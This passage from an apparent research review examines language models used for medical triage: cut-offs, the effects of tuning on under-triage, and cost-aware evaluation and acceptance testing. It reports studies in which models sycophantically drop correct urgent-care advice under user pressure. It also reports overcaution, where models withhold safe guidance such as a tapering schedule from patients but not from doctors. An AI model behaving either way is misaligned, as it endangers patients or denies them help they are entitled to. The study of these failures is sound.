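This approach has two advantages over a prompt. Lowering the cut-off can never reduce the number of escalations, whereas a prompt can have the opposite of its intended effect. It also works with models whose decisions don't change when the costs are stated. Wang and colleagues applied the best cut-off for each penalty to the models' stated confidence and improved every model's score on the hardest questions. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 when penalties were high. But a system that never answered would have scored 0, so the cut-off did not fully make up for GPT-5-mini's overconfidence.

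The results for triage are probably optimistic, because Yamin and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same cases they used to judge it. A cut-off can also fail when it is applied to new material. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and applied the result to another. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had never answered. When the two sets were swapped, the method was overcautious but did not do worse than never answering. A cut-off fitted in a city emergency department could fail in a similar way at a rural clinic, and nobody would notice unless clinicians there also reviewed cases.

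The number of emergencies limits how well a hospital can fit the cut-off. In one of Moon's tests, fitting the cut-off on 200 labelled questions was enough to do better than never answering, but 100 were too few. About a third to three-fifths of the models' answers to such questions were correct, however, so 200 questions gave plenty of both correct and incorrect answers. If 5% of patients have an emergency, 200 reviewed cases would include only about 10 emergencies, and one unusual patient could move the cut-off a long way. A hospital would need about 1,000 cases to include 50 emergencies, and it would have to repeat at least part of the review whenever the supplier changed the model.

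A fixed cut-off suits software that sorts messages or flags records, because that software already has to make a yes-or-no decision. It is harder to use in a chatbot, which explains its advice in words. If the cut-off indicates emergency care but the model has already written that the symptoms are probably harmless, the patient receives two conflicting messages. To avoid this, the developer would have to give the model the decision before it writes its answer, then check that the answer conveys that decision.

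## What instruction tuning and safety training contribute

A hospital can adjust a model's threshold for recommending urgent care without retraining it, but the default comes largely from training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word of ordinary text. They then tune it to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, producing an instruction-tuned model such as a chatbot. Researchers have suggested three ways this tuning could make a model too slow to recommend urgent care. It could teach the model to defer to users who play down their symptoms, to prefer reassuring answers, or to avoid making harmful statements more than it avoids leaving out a needed warning.

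### How tuning rewards answers

Tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and developers often train a separate reward model to predict their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives each answer, and σ is the function used earlier for probes. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, while keeping the language model close to an earlier version of itself (*MediEval*, 2025).

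*Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, reports that Med-PaLM 2 learned from physicians' rankings, while HuatuoGPT-o1 learned from GPT-4o's scores. Other developers add up separate scores for accuracy, logic and grounding in evidence. The accuracy score is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

None of these methods specifies how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, but each implies something about it. Scoring every wrong answer 0, for example, gives the two errors equal weight. With preference pairs, the weighting depends on the raters. A rater comparing two answers about a headache can see which is clearer and kinder, but never learns whether the patient had a bleed around the brain. A simple comparison also records only which answer the rater preferred, so a fatal omission can count for no more than a clumsy sentence.

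### Deference to users who play down symptoms

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, cite research showing that it grows with instruction tuning and that reward models favour it. A patient who doesn't want to go to hospital could therefore persuade a tuned model to withdraw correct advice to go.

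This happens often in *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026), a test of 20 models on 600 scripted conversations. The user first states an unsafe medical belief, then defends it over four more messages, citing personal experience, friends and online material before finally demanding agreement. The models endorsed the belief in 5.9% of their first answers, 58.5% of their second and 75.7% of their fifth. They did worst when the user was resisting care for worrying symptoms. An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the average endorsement rate across all five answers from 58% to about 44%.

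*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in three health chatbots that organisations in Kenya, South Africa and India run on WhatsApp. One simulated user was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. The Kenyan chatbot correctly told her to get urgent care, but when she said the bleeding had followed sex and had already stopped, it replied that light spotting was usually not a problem. The chatbot initially kept to its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after changes to its prompt and the surrounding software.

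Mittal and colleagues treat such remarks as adding no clinical information. That is too strict, because "it has stopped" is a new fact that may make a serious cause somewhat less likely. She should still go to hospital if the probability remains above the threshold. Some of the Kenyan failures were also unrelated to deference. In one, the software ended the conversation when the user politely acknowledged a warning, before anyone had dealt with the danger.

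Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found far less sycophancy in 1.2 million trials with five open models. When a user challenged a correct answer to a factual medical question with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time. The rate was 5.1% for laypeople and 9.0% for supposed physicians. When the false claim was already in the first message, the overall rate was 2.5%.

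A likely reason for the gap between these results is that Ping and colleagues asked about general facts, while Joy and Farhan asked what one particular person should do, which leaves more room for concessions. Joy and Farhan also counted an answer as unsafe if it included warnings but still supported the belief. The choice of models does not explain the gap. Qwen2.5-72B gave in to 9% of the challenges in the trials by Ping and colleagues but endorsed the unsafe belief in 65% of its answers in MedPRESS, and the figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 0.4% and 35%. The number of challenges does not explain it either, because most of the change in MedPRESS came after the first one. The MedPRESS conversations are closer to triage, but the rates probably overstate how often ordinary patients would get dangerous advice, since few would argue through four more messages.

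Deference can also lead models to recommend more care. Manoranjan and colleagues had simulated patients insist on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms, and nine models adopted it in 23.2% of conversations. Patients who only expressed doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of those who proposed one. The models were therefore responding to disagreement itself, so a frightened patient who thinks a headache is a tumour may change their advice as easily as one who thinks it is harmless.

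Deference cannot explain missed emergencies in which nobody played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged urgent cases slightly more often when no relative made a reassuring remark than when one did. At most, deference explains how a model drops a correct recommendation later in a conversation, which single-message tests do not measure.

### A preference for reassuring answers

Raters might also prefer a calm answer to an alarming one even when the user has expressed no opinion. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. A developer who trained on user satisfaction would then reward the chatbot for telling the pregnant woman not to worry.

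The best experimental evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them. The models' error rate on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across all four tasks in the study, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness.

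Fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and refused harmful requests about as often as before. Warmth itself therefore seems to have caused the errors.

But exam answers aren't ranked by urgency, so the extra errors might have been too cautious, not cautious enough, or neither. Warmth also differs from reassurance, since a worried friend is often the first person to say "go to hospital". AcuityBench showed that models' advice tends to become less urgent when they reply in conversation instead of choosing a multiple-choice option, which is what one would expect if raters had rewarded gentle replies. However, the same tuned models produced both kinds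 of answer, so the comparison doesn't show that tuning caused the difference.

### Penalties for harmful statements but not for silence

American doctors who fear lawsuits order unnecessary tests because courts punish a missing test more than a needless one. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) suggests that safety training may create a similar imbalance in language models. If developers penalise harmful statements heavily and harmful omissions hardly at all, an unsure model earns the most reward by saying little.

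Some published training methods concentrate on what a model says rather than what it omits. The risk categories in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) are dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, practising medicine without a licence, misinformation and discrimination. There is no separate category for failing to recommend urgent care, though telling someone with an emergency to stay at home would presumably count as dangerous advice. By contrast, *PatientAgentBench* (2026) gives its lowest mark to an answer that misses urgent symptoms, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) penalises both vague referrals and needless alarm. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how their training rewards treat missed emergencies and needless alarm.

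Gringras tested the idea on 60 scenarios, including emergencies, mental health crises, medication problems and end-of-life care. In six control scenarios, caution was the right response. Six models answered each scenario ten times, producing 3,600 responses. Each response could receive both a commission harm score, from 0 to 3, for dangerous statements and an omission harm score, from 0 to 4, for leaving out what the person needed.

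Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, in which a patient and a doctor ask about much the same case. In one, a patient who has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures, so the patient asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

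The table shows the average scores. The last two columns cover only the paired scenarios.

| Model | Commission harm | Omission harm, all scenarios | Omission harm, patient asks | Omission harm, doctor asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
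| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

Five of the six models left out more when a patient asked than when a doctor did, by 0.38 points on average. GPT-5.2 appears to do the reverse only because it returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions in the main run, and a blank answer scores 4 for omission. With the blanks excluded, it also left out more for patients.

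Gringras used a checklist of necessary actions and, before the test, marked those that safety training might discourage, such as giving a dose schedule. Models other than GPT-5.2 covered 82% of the marked actions for doctors and 69% for patients. For the other actions, the figures were almost equal, at 73% and 71%. General incompetence would not produce a gap concentrated in the marked actions.

### Limits of IatroBench

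Gringras wrote scenarios in which good care conflicts with caution and, apart from the controls, kept only those that triggered a cautious response from at least four models in pilot tests. The scores therefore don't indicate how often models withhold information in ordinary use. Besides who is asking, the two versions of each case differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and 14 of the 22 pairs have different reference answers.

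The results depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the 785 responses behind the table, including its own. Most of the responses came from a pilot run. Opus found an average gap of 0.38 between patients and doctors, while a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found 0.22. Gemini found a gap of only 0.06 for Opus, compared with Opus's own figure of 0.65, and a much larger gap for Llama 4. Both judges read the same text for 551 responses in which Opus found some omission harm, and Gemini found none in 477 of them.

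Much of that disagreement concerns whether a referral makes up for a refusal. Gemini's scoring rules cap omission harm at 1 if the answer offers at least one practical way forward, while the rules Opus used have no such cap. Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 responses by Gemini's rules, and their scores matched Gemini's about as well as they matched each other's. Opus had also scored few of those responses, so nobody has properly checked Opus's stricter scores against physicians' judgement.

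Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap. He ranked the models by public information about their training, and the correlation between rank and gap was 0.10 for the five he could compare. With only five models, a correlation would need to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant, so the test neither supports the prediction nor rules it out.

### Withholding is not under-triage

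Every time Opus refused to give the patient a schedule, it warned that stopping suddenly was dangerous and listed signs that might call for emergency care. It also suggested asking a pharmacist, an urgent care clinic or an emergency department for a temporary prescription. A triage test would count these answers as safe, or even as over-triage, because they direct the patient to care even though they withhold information. In the case of the asthma attack, by contrast, ChatGPT Health answered freely but told the patient to wait.

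Withholding guidance can also hurt people. Someone with heavy bleeding needs to know how to press on the wound while waiting for an ambulance, and a patient who has already tried every prescriber gains little from another referral. These harms need a different remedy from missed emergencies, since lowering the threshold for emergency care would not help the patient with the alprazolam.

This distinction is a serious problem for the idea that one-sided penalties cause missed emergencies. If a developer penalises harmful statements, "Go to the emergency department" is about the safest sentence a model can write, so such penalties should increase referrals. Gringras's scores offer a little support for this objection. On the ten emergency scenarios, omission harm averages 0.54 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for GPT-5.2, the two lowest averages among the six models, and Gringras had ranked these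 two as having the most safety training. However, most of these scores are each based on a single answer, and Opus assigned them all.

Many tuned models err towards caution. Almost all the errors of the 15 chatbots in the psychiatric test were over-triage, and the models that Yamin and colleagues tested behaved by default as though a miss was the worse error. When Zhou and Li gave GPT-4o-mini 12 worked examples, it under-triaged only 5.3% of online inquiries. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a more detailed prompt raised the share of non-urgent patients whom models triaged correctly from 48% to 73%, but lowered the share for patients who could look after themselves from 55% to 45%. These results make it hard to defend a general claim that tuning leads models to underestimate danger, though it could still do so in particular products or in long conversations.

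### Comparisons before and after tuning

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions can show what each stage of tuning contributes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) did this for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers release versions from several stages of training. On a set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% in the main chat version, DPO raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it down to 3.9%. The effect of tuning can therefore reverse from one stage to the next. However, the test measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, not whether it recognised an emergency.

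Medical fine-tuning has mixed effects too. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe replies to risky medical questions by 59.6 percentage points in one model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In another, whose training data included safety examples, it lowered the rate from 59.7% to 23.9%. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found almost no difference in total risk between three medical models and general ones, though two of the medical models gave less risky advice on doses and sounded more overconfident. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, resists pressure better than the general version. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma endorsed unsafe beliefs in 47.6% of its MedPRESS answers, compared with 61.4% for Gemma. Both models are tuned for chat, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effects of chat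 tuning.

Outside medicine, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced this bias to the tuning that turns models into chatbots. This is the closest result to a causal finding, but it may not apply to medicine, because sending a patient to hospital is the conventional, cautious choice, whereas acting in a moral dilemma often means harming someone.

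No published study appears to have tested the base and tuned versions of one model on the same medical emergencies, so the claim that tuning causes under-triage is untested.

### Training with unequal penalties

Whatever causes the misses, developers could train against them by penalising a miss more than a false alarm. If the penalty is three points for a miss and one for a false alarm, the model minimises its expected penalty by escalating every patient whose probability of an emergency is above 25%, by the same formula as before.

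*CRS-Triage* (2026) trained a triage system on emergency department records with penalties of this kind. Heavier penalties for under-triage consistently reduced it but increased over-triage. Equal penalties slightly improved overall performance but raised under-triage above the standard version's 9.6%. The researchers chose a ratio of 3 as a practical compromise, rather than basing it on how bad clinicians or patients consider a miss to be.

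*MediEval* applies a similar idea to preference training. It trains the model on pairs of statements about a patient, one that the evidence supports and one that it doesn't. It adds to DPO a penalty that grows with the square of the model's preference for the wrong statement, so confident mistakes are penalized far more than hesitant ones. The published pairs concern factual support, not urgency, but developers could use pairs in which the wrong answer sends home a patient who needs emergency care. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) searches automatically for prompts and programs that score well on a mixture of accuracy and the share of emergencies caught, without retraining the model.

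Changing the penalties mostly moves a system along its ROC curve, whereas better training material can raise the curve. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for telephone triage of eye problems, using clinical guidelines instead of human labels. The model recognised 4 of 42 emergencies before training and 29 afterwards. Its agreement with the correct triage level across all calls also rose, from 61.7% to 74.1%, so it had not simply begun to label every call an emergency. The callers were simulated, and the trained model still missed almost a third of the emergencies.

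Training also sets the same trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms for every user, and a clinic that wants a different one cannot retrain a commercial model. Training penalties are better suited to preventing gross errors than to setting the exact trade-off, which a clinic can adjust more easily with an external cut-off.

### An experiment that would test the causal claim

Researchers could start from one open base model and tune several copies on the same conversations, changing only the reward. One copy would learn from ordinary human preferences, a second would receive penalties for harmful statements alone, and a third would receive matching penalties for harmful omissions. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

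All the copies and the base model would then assess the same cases, including at least 100 different emergencies so that no single illness could dominate the result. A base model does not reliably answer questions, so the researchers would show every version a few worked examples and record the probability it gives to each level of urgency. They would use ROC curves to check whether tuning had made a model worse at ranking patients or had only moved its threshold. The tuned copies would also reply in free text. Each case would come in several styles, such as those in *BayesBench* (2026), where simulated patients report symptoms accurately, exaggerate them or play them down.

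The three explanations predict different results. If deference is the cause, tuned models should miss more emergencies than the base model mainly when patients play down their symptoms. If the cause is a preference for reassurance, the copy trained on human preferences should give less urgent advice even to neutral patients, especially in free text. If the cause is one-sided penalties, the second copy should leave out more instructions than the third, but it might tell just as many patients to go to hospital. If the base model already missed the same emergencies, the cause would lie in what it learned before tuning.

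## Evaluating a system whose errors have unequal costs

A hospital considering a language model has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. Published tests usually report accuracy, the F1 score or the AUROC, but each of these can give the more dangerous of two systems the higher score.

### Scores that favour the wrong system

Accuracy can rank two systems in the wrong order when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Systems A and B were compared earlier on 1,000 patients with 50 hazards among them. A misses 26 hazards and B misses 2.5, but B raises 171 more false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B is the better system. A still has the higher accuracy, 88% to B's 73%, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

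The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of hazards caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Researchers often use F1 when hazards are rare, because it leaves out the many harmless cases that a system correctly did not flag. But F1 still counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and A again scores higher, at 0.28 to 0.26. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements, and F1 was the only one that failed both. The first was that a measure should be at its best, on average, when a model's probabilities are correct. The second was that it should either be purely statistical or take proper account of the costs of errors.

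The AUROC depends only on how a system ranks patients, so it stays the same if every probability is ten times too low. Suppose one system has an AUROC of 0.95 but reports a tenth of the true probability of an emergency, and another has an AUROC of 0.85 and reports accurate probabilities. At a threshold of 1/11, the first system escalates only patients whose true probability is above 91%, so it would miss most emergencies despite its higher AUROC.

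*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes two real models that predict prostate cancer. The one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was miscalibrated. Neither model was more useful than doing a biopsy on every man with a raised blood marker, unless doctors would do a biopsy only when the risk of cancer was above 30%.

Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC is misleading. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that it often overstates a system's reliability, because it measures how the system would perform if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures ranking and is not meant to reflect the costs of errors. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness.

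Averaging sensitivity and specificity would put B ahead of A, at 84% to 69%, but this is partly luck because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, that average implies a threshold equal to the prevalence. The implied cost ratio is 19 at 5% prevalence, but only 1 in a test where half the cases are emergencies.

The same problem occurs with real triage tools. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD Symptom Checkers* (2023) tested now-outdated tools on 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT 4.0 agreed with the physicians on 76% of them and the symptom checker Ada on 62%. But ChatGPT's advice was unsafe for eight patients and overcautious for one, while Ada's was unsafe for five and overcautious for nine. Based on these small numbers, Ada is the better choice if unsafe advice is more than about 2.7 times as bad as overcautious advice.

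### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. The formula, as given in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, is:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold. The last fraction is the inverse of the cost ratio, so at a threshold of 1/11 each false alarm subtracts a tenth of what a caught hazard adds. System A catches 24 hazards with 95 false alarms, which gives 0.024 − 0.0095, or 0.0145. System B catches 47.5 with 266 false alarms, which gives 0.0209. Escalating everyone gives −0.045, and escalating nobody always gives 0.

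B's score is equivalent to catching about 21 hazards per 1,000 patients without any false alarms. A perfect system would score 0.05, the prevalence.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each system, one for escalating everyone and one for escalating nobody. The table gives points on the curves for A and B.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | System A | System B | Escalate everyone |
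|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/101 | 100 | 0.0231 | 0.0448 | 0.0405 |
| 1/21 | 20 | 0.0193 | 0.0342 | 0.0025 |
| 1/11 | 10 | 0.0145 | 0.0209 | −0.0450 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 0.0050 | −0.0057 | −0.1400 |

B is the best option in the first three rows. At a cost ratio of 5, A is best and B is worse than escalating nobody. A and B have fixed sensitivities and false-alarm rates, so only the weight on false alarms changes from row to row. If a system reports probabilities, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate also change with the threshold, and badly calibrated probabilities lower its net benefit.

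Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) warn in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* against using the decision curve to choose the threshold. Clinicians should first agree on a reasonable range of thresholds, based on the harm of each error, and then check whether the system is the best option across that range. Someone who looks at the curve first can pick a range that favors the system.

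In their 2023 paper, Vickers and colleagues also argue against requiring a statistically significant difference in net benefit. They describe a hypothetical model that would spare men unnecessary biopsies and that performed well in a study of 600 patients. Showing a statistically significant advantage over biopsying everyone at a threshold of 7.5% would take about 12,000 patients. They reason that a doctor has to decide about today's patient and should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, and that uncertainty is then a reason for more research.

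This argument is weaker for a language model that researchers have tested only on invented cases. The main doubt is whether those cases resemble the hospital's patients, and testing the model on more cases like them would not settle that. The hospital can also wait for the next study before buying the software, unlike a doctor who has to decide about a biopsy now.

### How far an error falls

On a scale with several levels, telling a patient with meningitis to stay at home is a worse error than sending them to hospital later the same day. Some safety scores count only the first error, so a dangerous system can get a perfect score.

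*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented cases of fever, based on statistics from 1,200 visits to Nigerian primary health centres. A model could refer the patient now, refer the patient the same day, or advise treatment at the centre. The safety score was the share of the 100 emergencies for which the model did not advise treatment at the centre, and all six models scored 100%. Two of them had an overall accuracy of 1% or less because the scoring program failed to find a triage level in nearly all the answers they gave, yet the safety score counted those unreadable answers as safe.

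*IyawoBench v2.0* renamed this score "lenient sensitivity" and added "strict sensitivity", the share of emergencies that the model refers immediately. It also introduced a cost matrix that assigns 20 to treating an emergency at the centre, 8 to referring it the same day, and between 1 and 3 to over-triage. The last column of the table applies this matrix to the published results.

| Model | Accuracy | Lenient sensitivity | Strict sensitivity | Mild cases kept at the centre | Average cost |
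|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 100% | 23% | 95% | 3.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B rated 77 of the 100 emergencies one level too low, and the lenient score counted none of these as errors. The model's average cost is about three times that of referring every patient immediately, which would be 1.2.

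Llama 3.3 70B has the highest accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower average cost under the published cost matrix. The published average costs are instead 1.86 for Llama and 1.91 for Claude, figures that the published matrix and results cannot produce. The conclusion that all three models have a formal "failure mode" is also wrong, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not meet the definition of any failure mode. Neither error affects the strict and lenient scores.

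A lenient score would also have hidden ChatGPT Health's failures. The system rated all 33 of the emergencies it missed only one level too low, so its lenient sensitivity was 100%.

Strict sensitivity has the opposite limitation, since it counts a same-day referral and advice to stay at home as equally bad. Reporting both scores, or counting errors of one, two and three levels separately as Zhu and colleagues did, shows the difference. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* has a category for severe under-triage, which covers errors of two or more levels and delayed or routine care for an emergency. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of an error, but it can be high even when a model misses emergencies. In that study, the models had kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 but under-triaged 8 to 22% of high-risk cases.

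### How many emergencies a test needs

A system that misses nothing in a small test may still miss many emergencies in use. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent emergencies is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. With no misses in 60 emergencies, the limit is 4.9%, and with none in 300, it is 1.0%. The limit is approximately 3/n.

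Each miss raises the number of emergencies a test needs to keep the upper limit at 5%, to 93 for one miss and 124 for two. Larger tests that allow some misses are also less likely to fail a good system. A system that really misses 2% of emergencies would fail a test that allows no misses in 60 emergencies about 70% of the time, but would fail one that allows two misses in 124 a little less than half the time.

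Few published tests are this large. The respiratory study had 50 high-risk questions, and ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of them, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 19%). Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition, but that advice is for estimating the AUROC and calibration precisely. A sample of that size is too small to establish a miss rate below 1%.

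These calculations assume that each emergency is a separate case, so versions of one vignette cannot count as different patients. If a model is tested on 15 versions of each of 20 emergencies, gets all 300 answers right, and always answers the versions of a case alike, it has passed only 20 independent tests. The upper limit on its miss rate for new emergencies is 14%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

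When answers to the versions of a case vary somewhat, the effective number of cases is:

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, k is the number of versions per case, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same case. With 64 answers, 16 versions per case and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of answers is about 7.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for this clustering by resampling whole vignettes when they calculated confidence intervals. Such methods correct the width of an interval, but they don't measure how a system handles illnesses that the test leaves out.

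Variants are useful instead for finding out whether details that should not matter change the advice. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024) used nine prompts on 391 simulated patients and repeated each combination ten times. This separates the variation between repeats of one prompt from the variation between prompts. Both matter to a patient, who gets only one answer. The respiratory study asked each question twice, and depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of the pairs of answers differed enough that a patient might have acted differently.

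### When physicians disagree about the right answer

An error rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. One author assigned all the correct levels in the first version of IyàwóBench, so nobody knows how often another clinician would have chosen differently. Adding raters reveals disagreement without resolving it, as the ambiguous cases in AcuityBench showed.

Many researchers drop disputed cases. The respiratory study excluded ten candidate questions because its panel could not settle on a stable reference answer. Dropping disputed cases makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but the test easier, as in the study of messages to an epilepsy clinic.

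Ramaswamy and colleagues instead accepted either of two adjacent urgency levels for borderline cases, which can hide a tendency to choose the lower one. When both emergency care and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. None of those answers counted as an error, but a hospital most concerned about missed emergencies would want to know about them.

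A test could also keep every physician's judgement and weight each error by the share of physicians who would call it one. If two of five physicians call a case an emergency, advice to wait would count as two-fifths of a miss, and emergency advice as three-fifths of a false alarm. At a cost ratio of 10, where a full false alarm costs 1, the advice to wait would cost 4 and the emergency advice 0.6. This method is an inference from the cost rule, and it can count the same caution twice, because a physician who votes for emergency care may think an emergency unlikely but too dangerous to risk. It would be safer to ask the physicians for probabilities, or to report results for undisputed and disputed cases separately.

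### False alarms in a test rich in emergencies

Researchers have good reason to include many emergencies in a test, because if 5% of patients have one, finding 300 would take about 6,000 consecutive patients. But such a test understates the burden of false alarms in use. System B would raise 0.3 false alarms for each hazard it caught if half the cases were emergencies, compared with 5.6 if 5% were.

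The mix of cases also distorts net benefit. When half the cases are emergencies and the threshold is 1/11, sending every patient to hospital scores 0.450, which looks almost as good as B's 0.461. When only 5% are emergencies, sending everyone does more harm than good at the same threshold.

Flores and colleagues describe a correction that weights each test case by its type's expected share of cases in use, divided by its share of the test. If half the test cases are emergencies and the hospital expects 5%, each emergency gets a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and every other case gets 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. They also propose averaging results over a range of prevalences when nobody knows the true one. *An assessment of the relationship between clinical utility and predictive ability measures* similarly recommends adjusting net benefit to the population in which clinicians will use a model.

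The weights correct the proportions of cases, but the result is reliable only if the harmless cases in the test resemble those in use. That is doubtful if the test has clear-cut sore throats and the clinic gets vague chest pains. A hospital can measure its false-alarm rate more directly on ordinary local messages, because harmless ones are easy to find. With 1,000 harmless messages, a measured rate of 28% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

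### An acceptance test

A hospital could combine these methods in a test that a system must pass before use. Suppose a clinic receives 200 patient messages a day, 10 of them urgent, and wants software to flag the urgent ones.

1. The clinic fixes the cost ratio, and a reasonable range around it, before it sees any results. This follows the published advice of Vickers and colleagues, and Yamin and colleagues also propose that clinicians specify a target ratio. The range may be wide. For one model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, or cost ratios from 19 to 1.5.

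2. It sets a minimum strict sensitivity for each type of hazard, such as strokes, drug reactions and suicide risk. With 60 separate cases of each type and no misses, it could rule out a miss rate above about 5% for each. This step is an inference, and Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed minimums of this kind. They argue that a demand for 90% sensitivity has no basis in decision analysis, because it can imply very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. The objection is sound if the minimum replaces net benefit. As an additional check, a minimum can expose a failure that an average conceals. If 5 of 50 hazards are strokes, a system can miss every stroke and still have a sensitivity of 90%.

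3. It caps the number of false alarms at what staff can handle. System A would flag about 24 messages a day and B about 63, of which 53 would be false alarms. If staff can promptly read only 40 flagged messages, B fails, even though its net benefit is higher at a cost ratio of 10. The cap is also an inference, from the limits on staff attention. The clinic could then ask for a different threshold or hire more staff.

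4. It tests the system in the form in which people will use it, with several phrasings, answer formats and repeat runs. The disaster triage study provides a published design for the phrasings and repeats, and the effect of answer format on earlier results is a reason to add that comparison. Two stricter rules are inferences. The system should pass with its worst realistic phrasing and not just on average, and an unreadable answer or a refusal should count as a failure to escalate.

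5. It compares the system with current practice on the same messages. Vickers and colleagues require a system to be better than escalating everyone and escalating nobody, and Van Calster and colleagues warn against comparing models tested on different populations. Including the clinic's present method, such as a nurse who reads messages in order of arrival, extends the same logic. The clinic should record how long urgent messages wait as well as whether staff eventually find them, because a flag is useful mainly if it shortens the delay.

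6. It accepts the system only if the system meets the minimums and the cap, and has the highest net benefit across the agreed range. The net benefit criterion comes from Vickers and colleagues, while combining it with the other two is an inference. If the clinic's range ran from 5 to 20, neither A nor B would qualify, because A is better below about 7.3 and B above it. The clinic would have to narrow the range by deciding more precisely how bad a missed message is, or look for a better system.

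## Safeguards in hospitals, clinics and consumer services

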